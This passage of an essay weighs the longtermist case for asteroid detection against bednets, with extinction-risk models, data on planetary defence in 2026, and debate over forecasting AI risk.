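Thorstad's assumptions look very different from Greaves and MacAskill's, but the resulting estimates of the cut in extinction risk are within a factor of two of each other. This is partly luck, because the differences offset each other. Thorstad gives an impact a far smaller chance of causing extinction, but he counts smaller and much more common asteroids and assumes that a warning always works.

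Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100. On the restricted estimate, the past survey does twice as much good as bednets, and further detection does about 1/900 as much. Spending $1.2 billion on bednets would save 300,000 people, while spending it on further detection would cut extinction risk by 1 in 300 billion. Further detection therefore does as much good as bednets only if the future holds at least 300,000 × 300 billion lives, or 9 × 10¹⁶, which is the last entry in the table.

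If ten billion people live in each century of the billion or so years that the Earth should stay habitable, that makes 10¹⁷ lives. So if humanity never leaves the Earth or grows much larger, further detection matches bednets only if we survive for nearly all of that time. But anyone who gives even a one-in-ten-billion chance to a Solar System civilisation of 10²⁷ lives also gets an expected 10¹⁷ lives. Whether further detection beats bednets therefore depends on the philosophical question of whether such tiny credences should count.

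Newberry's estimate for further detection is far more favourable, at just under $1,800 per life, assuming a future of 10¹⁴ lives. However, it uses the 1 in 150 million chance of an impact as the chance of extinction and omits the 5% chance that a warning would help. Restoring both of Newberry's earlier assumptions raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life.

The cost of the past survey is also uncertain. Newberry reports the $70 million estimate from 2013 but warns that it may be incomplete, and puts total spending by 2019 at about $600 million. At that cost, the survey saves only about 0.006 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, less than a quarter as many as bednets. Much of the later money was probably spent after the survey had found most of the large asteroids, so the right figure is likely between the two.

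The difference between past and further detection matters for donors today. One commenter in Mathers's Forum thread argued that a donor can always give to asteroid monitoring, so longtermism holds whenever someone is deciding where to give a dollar. David T replied that monitoring may already have enough money to warn us of a catastrophe. According to the title of an analysis that Newberry cites, NASA's planetary defence budget grew by more than 4,000% in ten years. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, further detection is about 1,700 times less cost-effective than the original survey, because the remaining risk is 100 times smaller and the search costs 17 times as much. Further detection still does about 11 times as much good per dollar as bednets on their low estimate of the future's size, so the commenter's argument still works if the future is that large. But the much stronger figures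 for the decision that Congress faced don't support it.

### The case without the far future

Asteroids over 1 km across would be worth finding even if none of them could cause extinction. NASA estimated in 1992 that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across could kill a quarter of the world's population, which Newberry takes to be 1.9 billion people. If such an impact has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in a century, and a warning has a 5% chance of averting the deaths, a survey to find these asteroids saves an expected 19,000 lives. The cost per life saved is about $31,600 if the survey cost $600 million, and about $3,700 if it cost $70 million, which is slightly less than with bednets.

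Thorstad suggests that Congress may have funded the survey because of its long-term benefits. David T doubted this, and judging by Newberry's numbers, Congress probably didn't need such a reason. Governments often value a statistical life at around $9 million, so the survey would easily have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. The funding is therefore weak evidence that legislators accept longtermist reasoning.

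The short-term benefits also make it harder for the survey to count as a swamping option, since its long-term benefits must be larger to qualify. On Thorstad's lowest estimate of future lives, the survey saves 1,700 lives in the long term, less than a tenth of the 19,000 it may save within a century. With 10¹⁴ future lives and Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, it saves about 33,000 in the long term. This is enough to pass the test, but the short-term benefits are still relevant.

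### Planetary defence in 2026

Astronomers know of more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids. About 900 are over 1 km across, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026), which gives the following figures by size.

| Diameter | Share found | Typical time between impacts | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | About 95% | 100,000 to 1 million years | Global catastrophe |
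| 140 m to 1 km | About 40% | About 10,000 years | A region or a continent |
| Under 140 m | About 10% of those over 45 m | Decades to centuries | A city |

Estimates for the middle group vary somewhat. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) cites an estimate that surveys have found roughly 47% of asteroids over 140 m. It also estimates, from the simulated orbits of five million near-Earth objects, that an asteroid over 140 m strikes the Earth about once in 11,000 years. That is about twice the rate in two other recent estimates, but only three of the simulated objects hit the Earth, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

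The best-known recent scare involved an asteroid from the smallest group. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, which is about 60 m across, in December 2024. Early the next year, they briefly put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Further observations ruled this out, although researchers then worried that it might hit the Moon and throw debris towards the Earth. *2024 YR4* (2026), which reports a search of images from 2016 for earlier sightings, cites an orbit that brings the asteroid to about 270,000 km from the Earth, give or take 69,000 km, which is closer than the Moon but still a clear miss. Even a hit would have threatened a city at most.

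Warning times for real impacts have so far been very short. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III* (2026) calculated the paths of known objects and reproduced twelve confirmed impacts on the Earth, using observations made an average of about 17 hours beforehand. The latest of the twelve asteroids, which entered the atmosphere over the Arafura Sea in May 2026, was only about 75 cm wide. The paper found only one predicted future impactor more than 10 m across, a 1.8 km object due to hit Jupiter in 2227.

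New telescopes should find many more of the undiscovered asteroids. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is a general-purpose telescope, but its ten-year survey should discover about 127,000 near-Earth objects, according to *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025). In the simulations, it detects 91% of those over 1 km and about 72% of those over 140 m. This may still not give enough warning. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) simulated asteroids on course to hit the Earth and found that Rubin would detect about 80% of those over 140 m before impact, but only 39% with more than a year's warning.

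NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to look for dangerous asteroids and comets. In October, NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component. According to the B612 Foundation's *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report on the Threat*, the 2017 report that Thorstad uses for his impact rate concluded that finding 90% of the asteroids over 140 m would require space telescopes.

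Most of the asteroids these telescopes will find are far too small to cause extinction. They could still kill enormous numbers of people, and the search for them meets all three criteria, but the main reason to fund it is the lives it could save in the next century or so. The longtermist case for asteroid detection was once strong but is now much weaker, largely because the Spaceguard Survey succeeded.

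Comets are a partial exception. Newberry thinks they may pose about as much risk of a catastrophic impact as the remaining asteroids, around 1 in 120,000 over the next century. But they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where they are extremely hard to see, so a comet search would probably cost much more for the same benefit.

### What a warning would be worth

Asteroid deflection has progressed since Newberry wrote in 2021. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 m across that orbits a larger asteroid. The impact cut Dimorphos's orbital period by about half an hour. The European Space Agency has since sent the Hera probe to examine the result. SpacePolicyOnline's *What’s Happening in Space Policy November 22-29, 2026* (2026) listed the release of Hera's images of Dimorphos for that week.

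DART proved that people can change an asteroid's path, but a 10 km asteroid of the same density would have about 240,000 times the mass of Dimorphos. An earlier US expert committee considered four types of defence, including evacuation and shelter. According to ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and countering near-Earth objects*, the committee concluded that together these could deal with any near-Earth object, "except the most energetic ones", if the warning came early enough. The defences are therefore least reliable against the objects most likely to cause extinction, which matter most to the longtermist case.

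For the largest asteroids, much may therefore depend on surviving the impact. Thorstad mentions more resilient food supplies, protected infrastructure and institutions that could keep governments working and maintain order. He thinks such measures could well save humanity even if they failed to prevent millions of deaths. The break-even point for further detection falls from 9 × 10¹⁶ future lives to 9 × 10¹⁵ if these measures would remove half the extinction risk, and rises to 9 × 10¹⁷ if they would remove only 0.5%. Better telescopes can't narrow that range, because it depends on how well people would cope with years of failed harvests.

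## Exogenous risk and regular occurrence: when a hazard's frequency can be known

The first two criteria are connected because a past rate predicts the future only while the process that produced it stays the same. Human activity doesn't change the supply of asteroids, but many other hazards come from people, who may change their behavior as soon as others start to defend themselves.

### Hazards that react to defences

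Suppose attackers strike a city 100 times a year, and the city builds a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If the attackers carry on as before, ten attacks a year get through. If they try five times as often, 50 get through, so successful attacks fall by 50 a year instead of the 90 the planners expected. The planners' record of past attacks was accurate, but it came from a time when the attackers had no defence to overcome.

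Reactions can also help the defender. Governments can deter an enemy or negotiate with one, which they can't do with an asteroid, and companies emit less carbon when a government taxes it. So a risk that isn't exogenous may be easier to reduce, even though it is harder to forecast.

Exogeneity also gives forecasters a clear baseline. A reader made this point in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Deciding whether to fund an asteroid search requires knowing the chance of an impact if nobody acts, which astronomers can work out while ignoring human activity. AI exists only because people build it, so ignoring human activity leaves no risk to estimate. Forecasters could imagine AI becoming more capable while nobody works on safety, but companies already try to make their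 systems controllable because that improves the product. Climate change falls somewhere in between, because people cause it but one can still describe fairly clearly what would happen without any effort to prevent it.

Many hazards are partly exogenous. Natural pandemics start when a pathogen passes from animals to people, which is more likely where people clear forests or crowd livestock together, and air travel spreads the disease much faster than it could have spread among foragers. Viruses also evolve around vaccines, though without the foresight of a human enemy. Solar storms have an exogenous source, but the harm they do depends on our technology. A storm that our ancestors would have noticed only as a bright aurora could now disable power grids, so the record of past storms is a much better guide to the next storm than to the damage it will do.

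A defence against a natural hazard can create a human one, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might be able to push one towards it. Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox raised this worry in a 1964 book, decades before the astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous, according to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on small solar system bodies. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of a natural strike by an asteroid over 10 km across at 1 in 150 million in the next century. If the ability to deflect such asteroids created a greater chance of a deliberate strike over the same period, it would add more risk than it removed.

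The essay nevertheless argues that the danger is small for now. Most pushes would make an asteroid miss the Earth, so deflecting one away takes far less precision than aiming one to hit. An asteroid could also take months to arrive, giving the intended victims time to push it away, and anyone with the means to move a large one could build other weapons of mass destruction more cheaply. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had suggested that deliberate deflection could be the greatest threat from space this century, but it revised its page in December 2024 to reflect these arguments. The threat may grow if people settle other planets, because settlers on Mars could bombard the Earth without harming their own world.

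### The constant-rate model

The simplest model of a regular hazard assumes that it strikes at a constant average rate λ, whatever has happened before. The chance of at least one strike within t years is then

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

Thorstad's figure for asteroids over 1 km across is one impact every 600,000 years, so λ is 1/600,000 per year. Over a century, λt is 1/6,000, and P is almost the same. Over 10,000 years the chance rises to 1.7%. Over 600,000 years it is only 63%, because some periods of that length contain several impacts and others contain none. In this model, the time since the last impact doesn't affect the chance of another. Even if no large asteroid has struck for a million years, the chance of an impact in the coming century is still 1 in 6,000.

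This figure is right for someone who knows only the long-run rate. Once astronomers have tracked individual asteroids, they can forecast the next century from the orbits. The long-run rate therefore matters most before astronomers have done that tracking, as was the case when Congress funded the survey.

We can estimate λ by counting the events in a record and dividing by the record's length. With n events, the typical error is about 1/√n of the estimate, or 10% for 100 events and 50% for four. Large impacts are too rare to count this way, so, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain, researchers observe thousands of small impacts and extrapolate from the relationship between impact energy and frequency. They then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

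*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects estimates for several natural hazards. The last column below shows the results of applying the constant-rate formula to them.

| Hazard | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
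| Supervolcanic eruption, older estimate | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption, newer estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

The two supervolcano estimates both cover eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, but they differ by a factor of 65. Researchers may disagree widely about a hazard's rate even when it is exogenous, has recurred for millions of years and has left traces in rock.

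### States and transitions

The constant-rate model suits what Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called state risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular condition. It builds up over time, so an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, which is a reason to deal with the risk soon. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. Its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes, so there is no general reason to hurry or to delay.

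Treating one kind of risk as the other can produce enormous errors. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay that criticises Thorstad, calculates that if this rate never changed, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. If the same risk over the first century came entirely from one dangerous transition, with no risk afterwards, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would still be about 90%.

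Uncertainty about the rate matters too. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible might be tempted to use the average, 0.055% a year, which gives a 0.4% chance of surviving 10,000 years. But they should average the chances of survival instead:

½ × exp(−10) + ½ × exp(−1) ≈ 18%

The lower rate accounts for nearly all of this, because humanity probably wouldn't last that long at the higher rate. The essay adds that some suspected risks may not exist. If superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, turns out to be impossible, it will never cause extinction.

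The line between states and transitions isn't always sharp. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but it created a risk that will last as long as the weapons do. And if every century brings a dangerous new invention, a long series of transitions will add up to something like a state risk.

A transition that happens only once has no rate of recurrence, so the criterion of regular occurrence excludes all risks from such transitions, however large or well understood they are. These could make up most of the total risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the time before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself.

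### Human hazards that recur

A hazard can meet either criterion without the other.

| | Rate can be estimated | No rate to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions | Vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy all matter |
| Human in origin | Wars, laboratory accidents | The first use of a radically new technology, such as superintelligent AI |

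Physicists can offer only an upper limit on how often vacuum collapse happens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate of less than once in a billion years.

The bottom left cell poses the biggest problem for the view that exogeneity is essential. Drivers react to speed cameras, to the weather and to each other, but insurers still predict accidents well because the reactions of millions of drivers largely average out. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses, which is accurate enough to run a business. Insurers need a stable process with many cases, and exogeneity is only one reason a process might be stable.

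The rates of wars and laboratory accidents are less stable. A laboratory that has had an accident usually changes its procedures, and treaties and new weapons affect when countries fight. Extrapolating from small cases to large ones is also harder. The same physics applies to small and large asteroids, but a count of minor laboratory infections is weak evidence of the chance that one will start a pandemic, because that chance depends on which pathogens researchers choose to work with. Past rates are still evidence, but they should get less weight the further one projects them.

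### What humanity's survival implies

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on the total extinction risk from natural causes, including any that nobody has thought of. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards cause extinction at a constant rate μ, the chance of surviving that long is exp(−200,000μ). At a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, this chance is 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it is about one in a million. So the true rate is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. An earlier starting date gives tighter limits.

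| Start of the record | Length | Extinction risk per century, probable limit | Extinction risk per century, near-certain limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 years | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 0.01% | 0.07% |

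The 10% is the chance of the evidence if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is higher than that, which would also depend on how plausible high rates seemed beforehand.

Other evidence suggests that the true rate is well below these limits. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per species per million years, or about 0.02% per century. Species closely related to humans typically lasted 620,000 years according to the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in it.

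Only a species that has survived can count the years it has survived, so our long history may simply reflect luck, a problem known as survivorship bias. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. Suppose that extinction strikes once in 1,000 years on average, and that science takes a million years on average but could arise by chance at any time. Nearly all such species die out before they develop science, and the few that do develop it typically do so after only about 1,000 years. Our history is 200 times longer, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate even after allowing for luck. In this model, correcting for survivorship bias raises the estimated limit on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, no matter how slowly science tends to develop.

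The correction fails if science cannot appear before a species is about 200,000 years old. Every species that studied its own past would then find a long record of survival, even if extinction were very common, so the record would be no evidence of how common extinction is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it implausible that developing science earlier was nearly impossible. They point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is weak evidence about science, which came much later everywhere. The extinction rates of other mammals are a better check, since the survival of most other species had little effect on whether humans would develop science.

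The limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a country might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. Such risks can still be compared with the limit. Anyone who thinks natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or at least 87 times if the probable limit is used.

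The limit also does not cover the collapse of civilisation. People lived without cities, power grids or global trade for nearly all of those 200,000 years, so their survival is little evidence of how well a society that depends on these things would cope. Natural hazards may be more likely to cause an unrecoverable collapse than extinction.

Together, though, the exogenous hazards that meet the first criterion probably carry at most a 0.1% chance of human extinction per century. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.1% chance is still an expected loss of about 100 billion lives, so small risks can be well worth reducing. But if human activities pose a larger threat, the criterion leaves out most of the total extinction risk.

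The historical record can't rule out a high risk of nuclear war. By the end of 2026, the world had gone 81 years without one. The reasoning that limits the risk of natural extinction to 1 in 87,000 per year limits the risk of nuclear war only to about 1 in 35 per year, and a risk that high would make a nuclear war almost certain within a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. On his estimate, if 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the extinction risk in that year alone would have been at least 1 in 3,000, or 29 times the probable limit for all natural hazards. The 0.1% is only an assumption, and they admit that comparisons with human-made risks are far more speculative than their limit on natural ones.

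Regular occurrence has a similar effect. No hazard has a record of human extinctions, and one that killed everyone every few thousand years would have ended humanity long ago. Records of smaller disasters show how often a hazard strikes, but someone still has to judge how likely it is to kill everyone. On the newer estimate, supervolcanic eruptions are about five times more frequent than the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year, so if the limit is right, at most about a fifth of them can cause extinction.

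### Probabilities without a reference class

Most risk estimates rest on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question to serve as a guide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existential risk from AI has no such class, and that governments should therefore not base policy on estimates of its probability. They admit that having a reference class is a matter of degree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which would have had no precedent, belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

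A forecaster without past cases can sometimes reason from theory, as researchers partly do with asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Forecasters must then rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In Karger and colleagues' forecasting tournament, the 75th percentile of AI specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of superforecasters' estimates.

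Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't settle such disagreements by trusting the forecasters with the best records, because records don't show who is good at judging very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in 100, and then by a small amount. The average difference in their Brier scores is less than one in a million, while luck changes the score on a single question by about 0.3. It would take around a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about 100 million.

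These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. A purpose-built test could be much shorter. Suppose both forecasters answer the same 1,000 questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. About five of the events should happen, but the second forecaster's answers imply ten, so the better forecaster would usually win. Testing who can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would still take tens of thousands of questions. Skill on questions that are answered quickly may also not carry over to forecasting extinction.

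Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that forecast it, and the scoring can push estimates up further. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover their score, so an unsure forecaster is safer answering near the top of their range.

Part of their case is about political legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using the forecasts, so this part of the argument does not apply to philanthropists, although the unreliability of the numbers is still a problem for them.

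*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) develops the argument further, adding that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. It recommends policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. In the newsletter of the same name, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May 2026 that precaution is sometimes justified, but held that the justification must be stronger when a government restricts an activity before there is clear evidence that the activity will do harm.

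One reader of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. A note to the essay says that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for a debate about regulation, but it doesn't help a donor with $1 million choose which cause to support.

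Toby Ord accepts that ordinary statistical methods don't work for existential risks. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that it might take 1,000 trials to measure a 1% chance accurately, whereas humanity could not learn from even one existential catastrophe. He concludes that people have to use evidential probabilities, which rest on the best available evidence and some forward thinking. He concedes that scientists are less comfortable with them and that they could lead people to overreact.

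*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities on the grounds that they make forecasters accountable, since anyone can check who has been right about AI progress so far. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are useful but don't think success at forecasting AI progress shows skill at forecasting extinction. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their attempt to put speculative risks in a separate, lower-priority class.

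Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. The practical question is how useful the number is. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement, that 0.5% was surely too low and that more than 10% might be right. The exact figure hardly mattered to the essay, which only needed the chance not to be tiny. It would matter much more to a donor choosing between bednets and a project that did about as much expected good, because an estimate ten times higher or lower would change which one to fund.

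## Tractable solutions and lasting effects

Knowing how often a hazard strikes helps a donor only if someone can do something about it. The third criterion requires a known measure and a predictable reduction in risk, and the asteroid search met both requirements. Longtermists also need the benefit to last, which David T may have had in mind when he wrote of "sustainable" solutions. A lasting benefit is the hardest requirement to meet, because how long humanity survives depends on every other danger it faces.

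### Known measures and predictable reductions

A gamma-ray burst is a brief, extremely powerful beam of radiation, typically from a collapsing star. One that hit the Earth from a few thousand light-years away could destroy much of the ozone layer. The hazard is exogenous, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rate of one in 170 million years, so it meets the first two criteria. But nobody can stop a distant star from collapsing, and because the radiation travels at the speed of light, no signal from the burst could arrive before the radiation does.

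Stored food could still limit the harm from a gamma-ray burst by helping survivors through years of failed harvests, as it could after an asteroid impact. Gamma-ray bursts therefore fail the criterion if a solution has to address the source of the risk, but come closer to passing if it only has to reduce the damage. Even then, nobody can predict how much a given stockpile would lower the chance of extinction.

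Effective altruists usually treat tractability as a matter of degree. In *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) define it as the progress that each extra unit of work makes on a problem. By that definition, a project with a 1% chance of cutting extinction risk by one in a million is as tractable as an equally expensive project that is certain to cut it by one in 100 million. On a strict reading of the third criterion, only the second project qualifies.

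Greaves and MacAskill think that longtermists don't need to know of a solution today. Besides paying for research, a society could put money into a fund that pays out only when a good enough opportunity appears. They concede that a future government might misuse the fund, but think that legal safeguards and compound returns could make up for this. An objector would then have to show that nothing useful can be done now and that this will almost certainly never change. Waiting suits gamma-ray bursts well, since the chance of one in the next thousand years is only 1 in 170,000, but it is much less suitable for a danger that might arrive within a few decades.

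### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill also explain how an action's effects could last. They picture history as a path through the detailed conditions that the world could be in at any one moment. A persistent state is a set of these conditions in which the world, once it enters, is expected to stay for an extremely long time. Suppose the world might soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other. Making the better one more likely would have an effect that does not wash out quickly, because neither state is likely to end soon.

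Greaves and MacAskill's clearest example of a persistent state is extinction, since the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. They also count humanity's survival as a persistent state, because its expected duration is vast. If lives are good on average, survival is also better than extinction at every later time. For other pairs of states, such as different values locked in by advanced AI, further argument is needed to show which is better and whether either would last.

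Survival is less clearly a persistent state than extinction. Humanity is already surviving, and the definition counts this state as persistent if humanity would stay in it for long enough on average. Suppose there is a 99% chance that humanity dies out within a thousand years and a 1% chance that it lasts a billion. Its expected future is about ten million years, which is long enough to count as persistent, even though humanity will almost certainly be gone within a thousand. Almost all the value of preventing extinction then comes from the 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

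### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill uses a different test in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill and colleagues set it out formally. The significance of a state of affairs is the average value it adds per unit of time, and its persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that would not have happened without the action, as *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* explains in a guide to the book. Multiplying the three gives the value of the action:

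ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency

Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate gives humanity's survival a significance of 10¹⁰ lives per century and a persistence of 10,000 centuries. The asteroid survey cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3 billion, which is roughly the contingency of survival on the survey. Multiplying the three gives about 33,000 lives. The contingency is tiny because humanity would almost certainly have avoided a large impact even without the survey.

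An action can do very well on one factor and still be worth little. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) that a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground could stay there for a million years. Its position would be persistent and highly contingent on whoever buried it, but it would matter to nobody. A scientist who makes an important discovery a year before a rival may produce significant knowledge that lasts for centuries, but only the first year of having it is contingent on that scientist.

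MacAskill's test measures how much an action would achieve, regardless of how good the evidence is. The three criteria are mostly about the evidence, and leave out significance and persistence. For example, an attempt to improve a civilisation's values might score highly on all of MacAskill's factors if it worked, even if there were hardly any evidence that it would.

### How background risk shortens the future

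Saving humanity from an asteroid does much less good if something else is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. Thorstad works through this problem in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Each century of human life has value v, and in each century there is a chance r that humanity dies out, in which case that century and all later ones are worth nothing. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

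v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks as they are. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which adds up to v/r. The action raises the chance of surviving by fr, so its value is

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. The larger cut protects a shorter expected future. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one more century of human life.

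An absolute cut of δ, such as one percentage point, is worth δv/r, so the same cut is worth less when r is higher. This is the right formula for asteroids, because the size of the asteroid hazard doesn't depend on other risks. Asteroids are also such a small part of the total risk that nearly all of r is background risk, meaning risk from other sources.

With ten billion lives per century and r at 20%, v/r is 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. For the original asteroid survey to match bednets, v/r would have to be 5 × 10¹³, a thousand times higher. The table shows how the survey does at different levels of risk, using Greaves and MacAskill's estimates that it cost $71 million and reduced extinction risk by 1 in 3 billion.

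| Extinction risk per century | Expected lives at stake | Lives the survey saves | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 17 | $4.3 million |
| 1% | 10¹² | 330 | $210,000 |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 3,300 | $21,000 |
| 0.01% | 10¹⁴ | 33,000 | $2,100 |

Bednets save a life for $4,000, so only the last row is more cost-effective. Ord puts the risk from all natural hazards at 1 in 10,000 per century, which is the figure in that row. But he puts the total risk for this century at one in six. If the total stayed that high, the survey would save about 20 lives.

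People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have less reason to look for asteroids, unless they expect the danger to pass. This doesn't apply in the same way to work on the main source of the danger. If most of the risk comes from advanced AI, and a safety project would remove a fixed fraction of that risk, then the project removes more risk in absolute terms when the risk from AI is higher, which offsets the shorter expected future.

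Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often overlook how long a reduction in risk lasts. Bostrom, for example, calculated that if a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This holds for a cut in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires keeping the risk to about two in a million per century, and making this century slightly safer does not by itself make the later ones that safe.

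The model assumes that every century is equally valuable, but Thorstad also tests what happens if value grows. If a century's value rises in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r instead of fv. If it rises with the square of the time elapsed, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². When r is 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century of present-day life in the first case and 4.5 centuries in the second. When r is 0.2%, it is worth 50 centuries in the first case and about 50,000 in the second.

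The longtermist argument could still hold at high risk if growth came quickly enough. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. If it then settled the Solar System and supported 10¹⁹ lives per century, the expected gain would be about 4 × 10¹⁸ lives, far more than is needed to justify the asteroid survey. If settlement took 100 centuries, the chance of surviving that long would be 1 in 5 billion, and the expected gain would fall to eight billion lives.

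The population could also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At most 30 billion more people would then be born, even if nothing ever killed humanity off, and the survey would save about ten future lives. Fertility may not stay below replacement for thousands of years, but a steady population of ten billion isn't a safe assumption either.

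### The time-of-perils reply

Longtermists who think the risk is high now usually expect it to fall. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) quotes a passage in which Parfit described the coming centuries as humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period", which people would get through if they behaved sensibly. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils. On this view, new technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it, and those who get through this period will be much safer.

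Thorstad adds this to his model. The risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a lower level r_l for good. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then roughly

fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v/r_l

The first factor is the extra chance of surviving this century, the second is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and the third is the value of the safe future after them. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% relative cut when r is 20%, measured in centuries of present-day human life.

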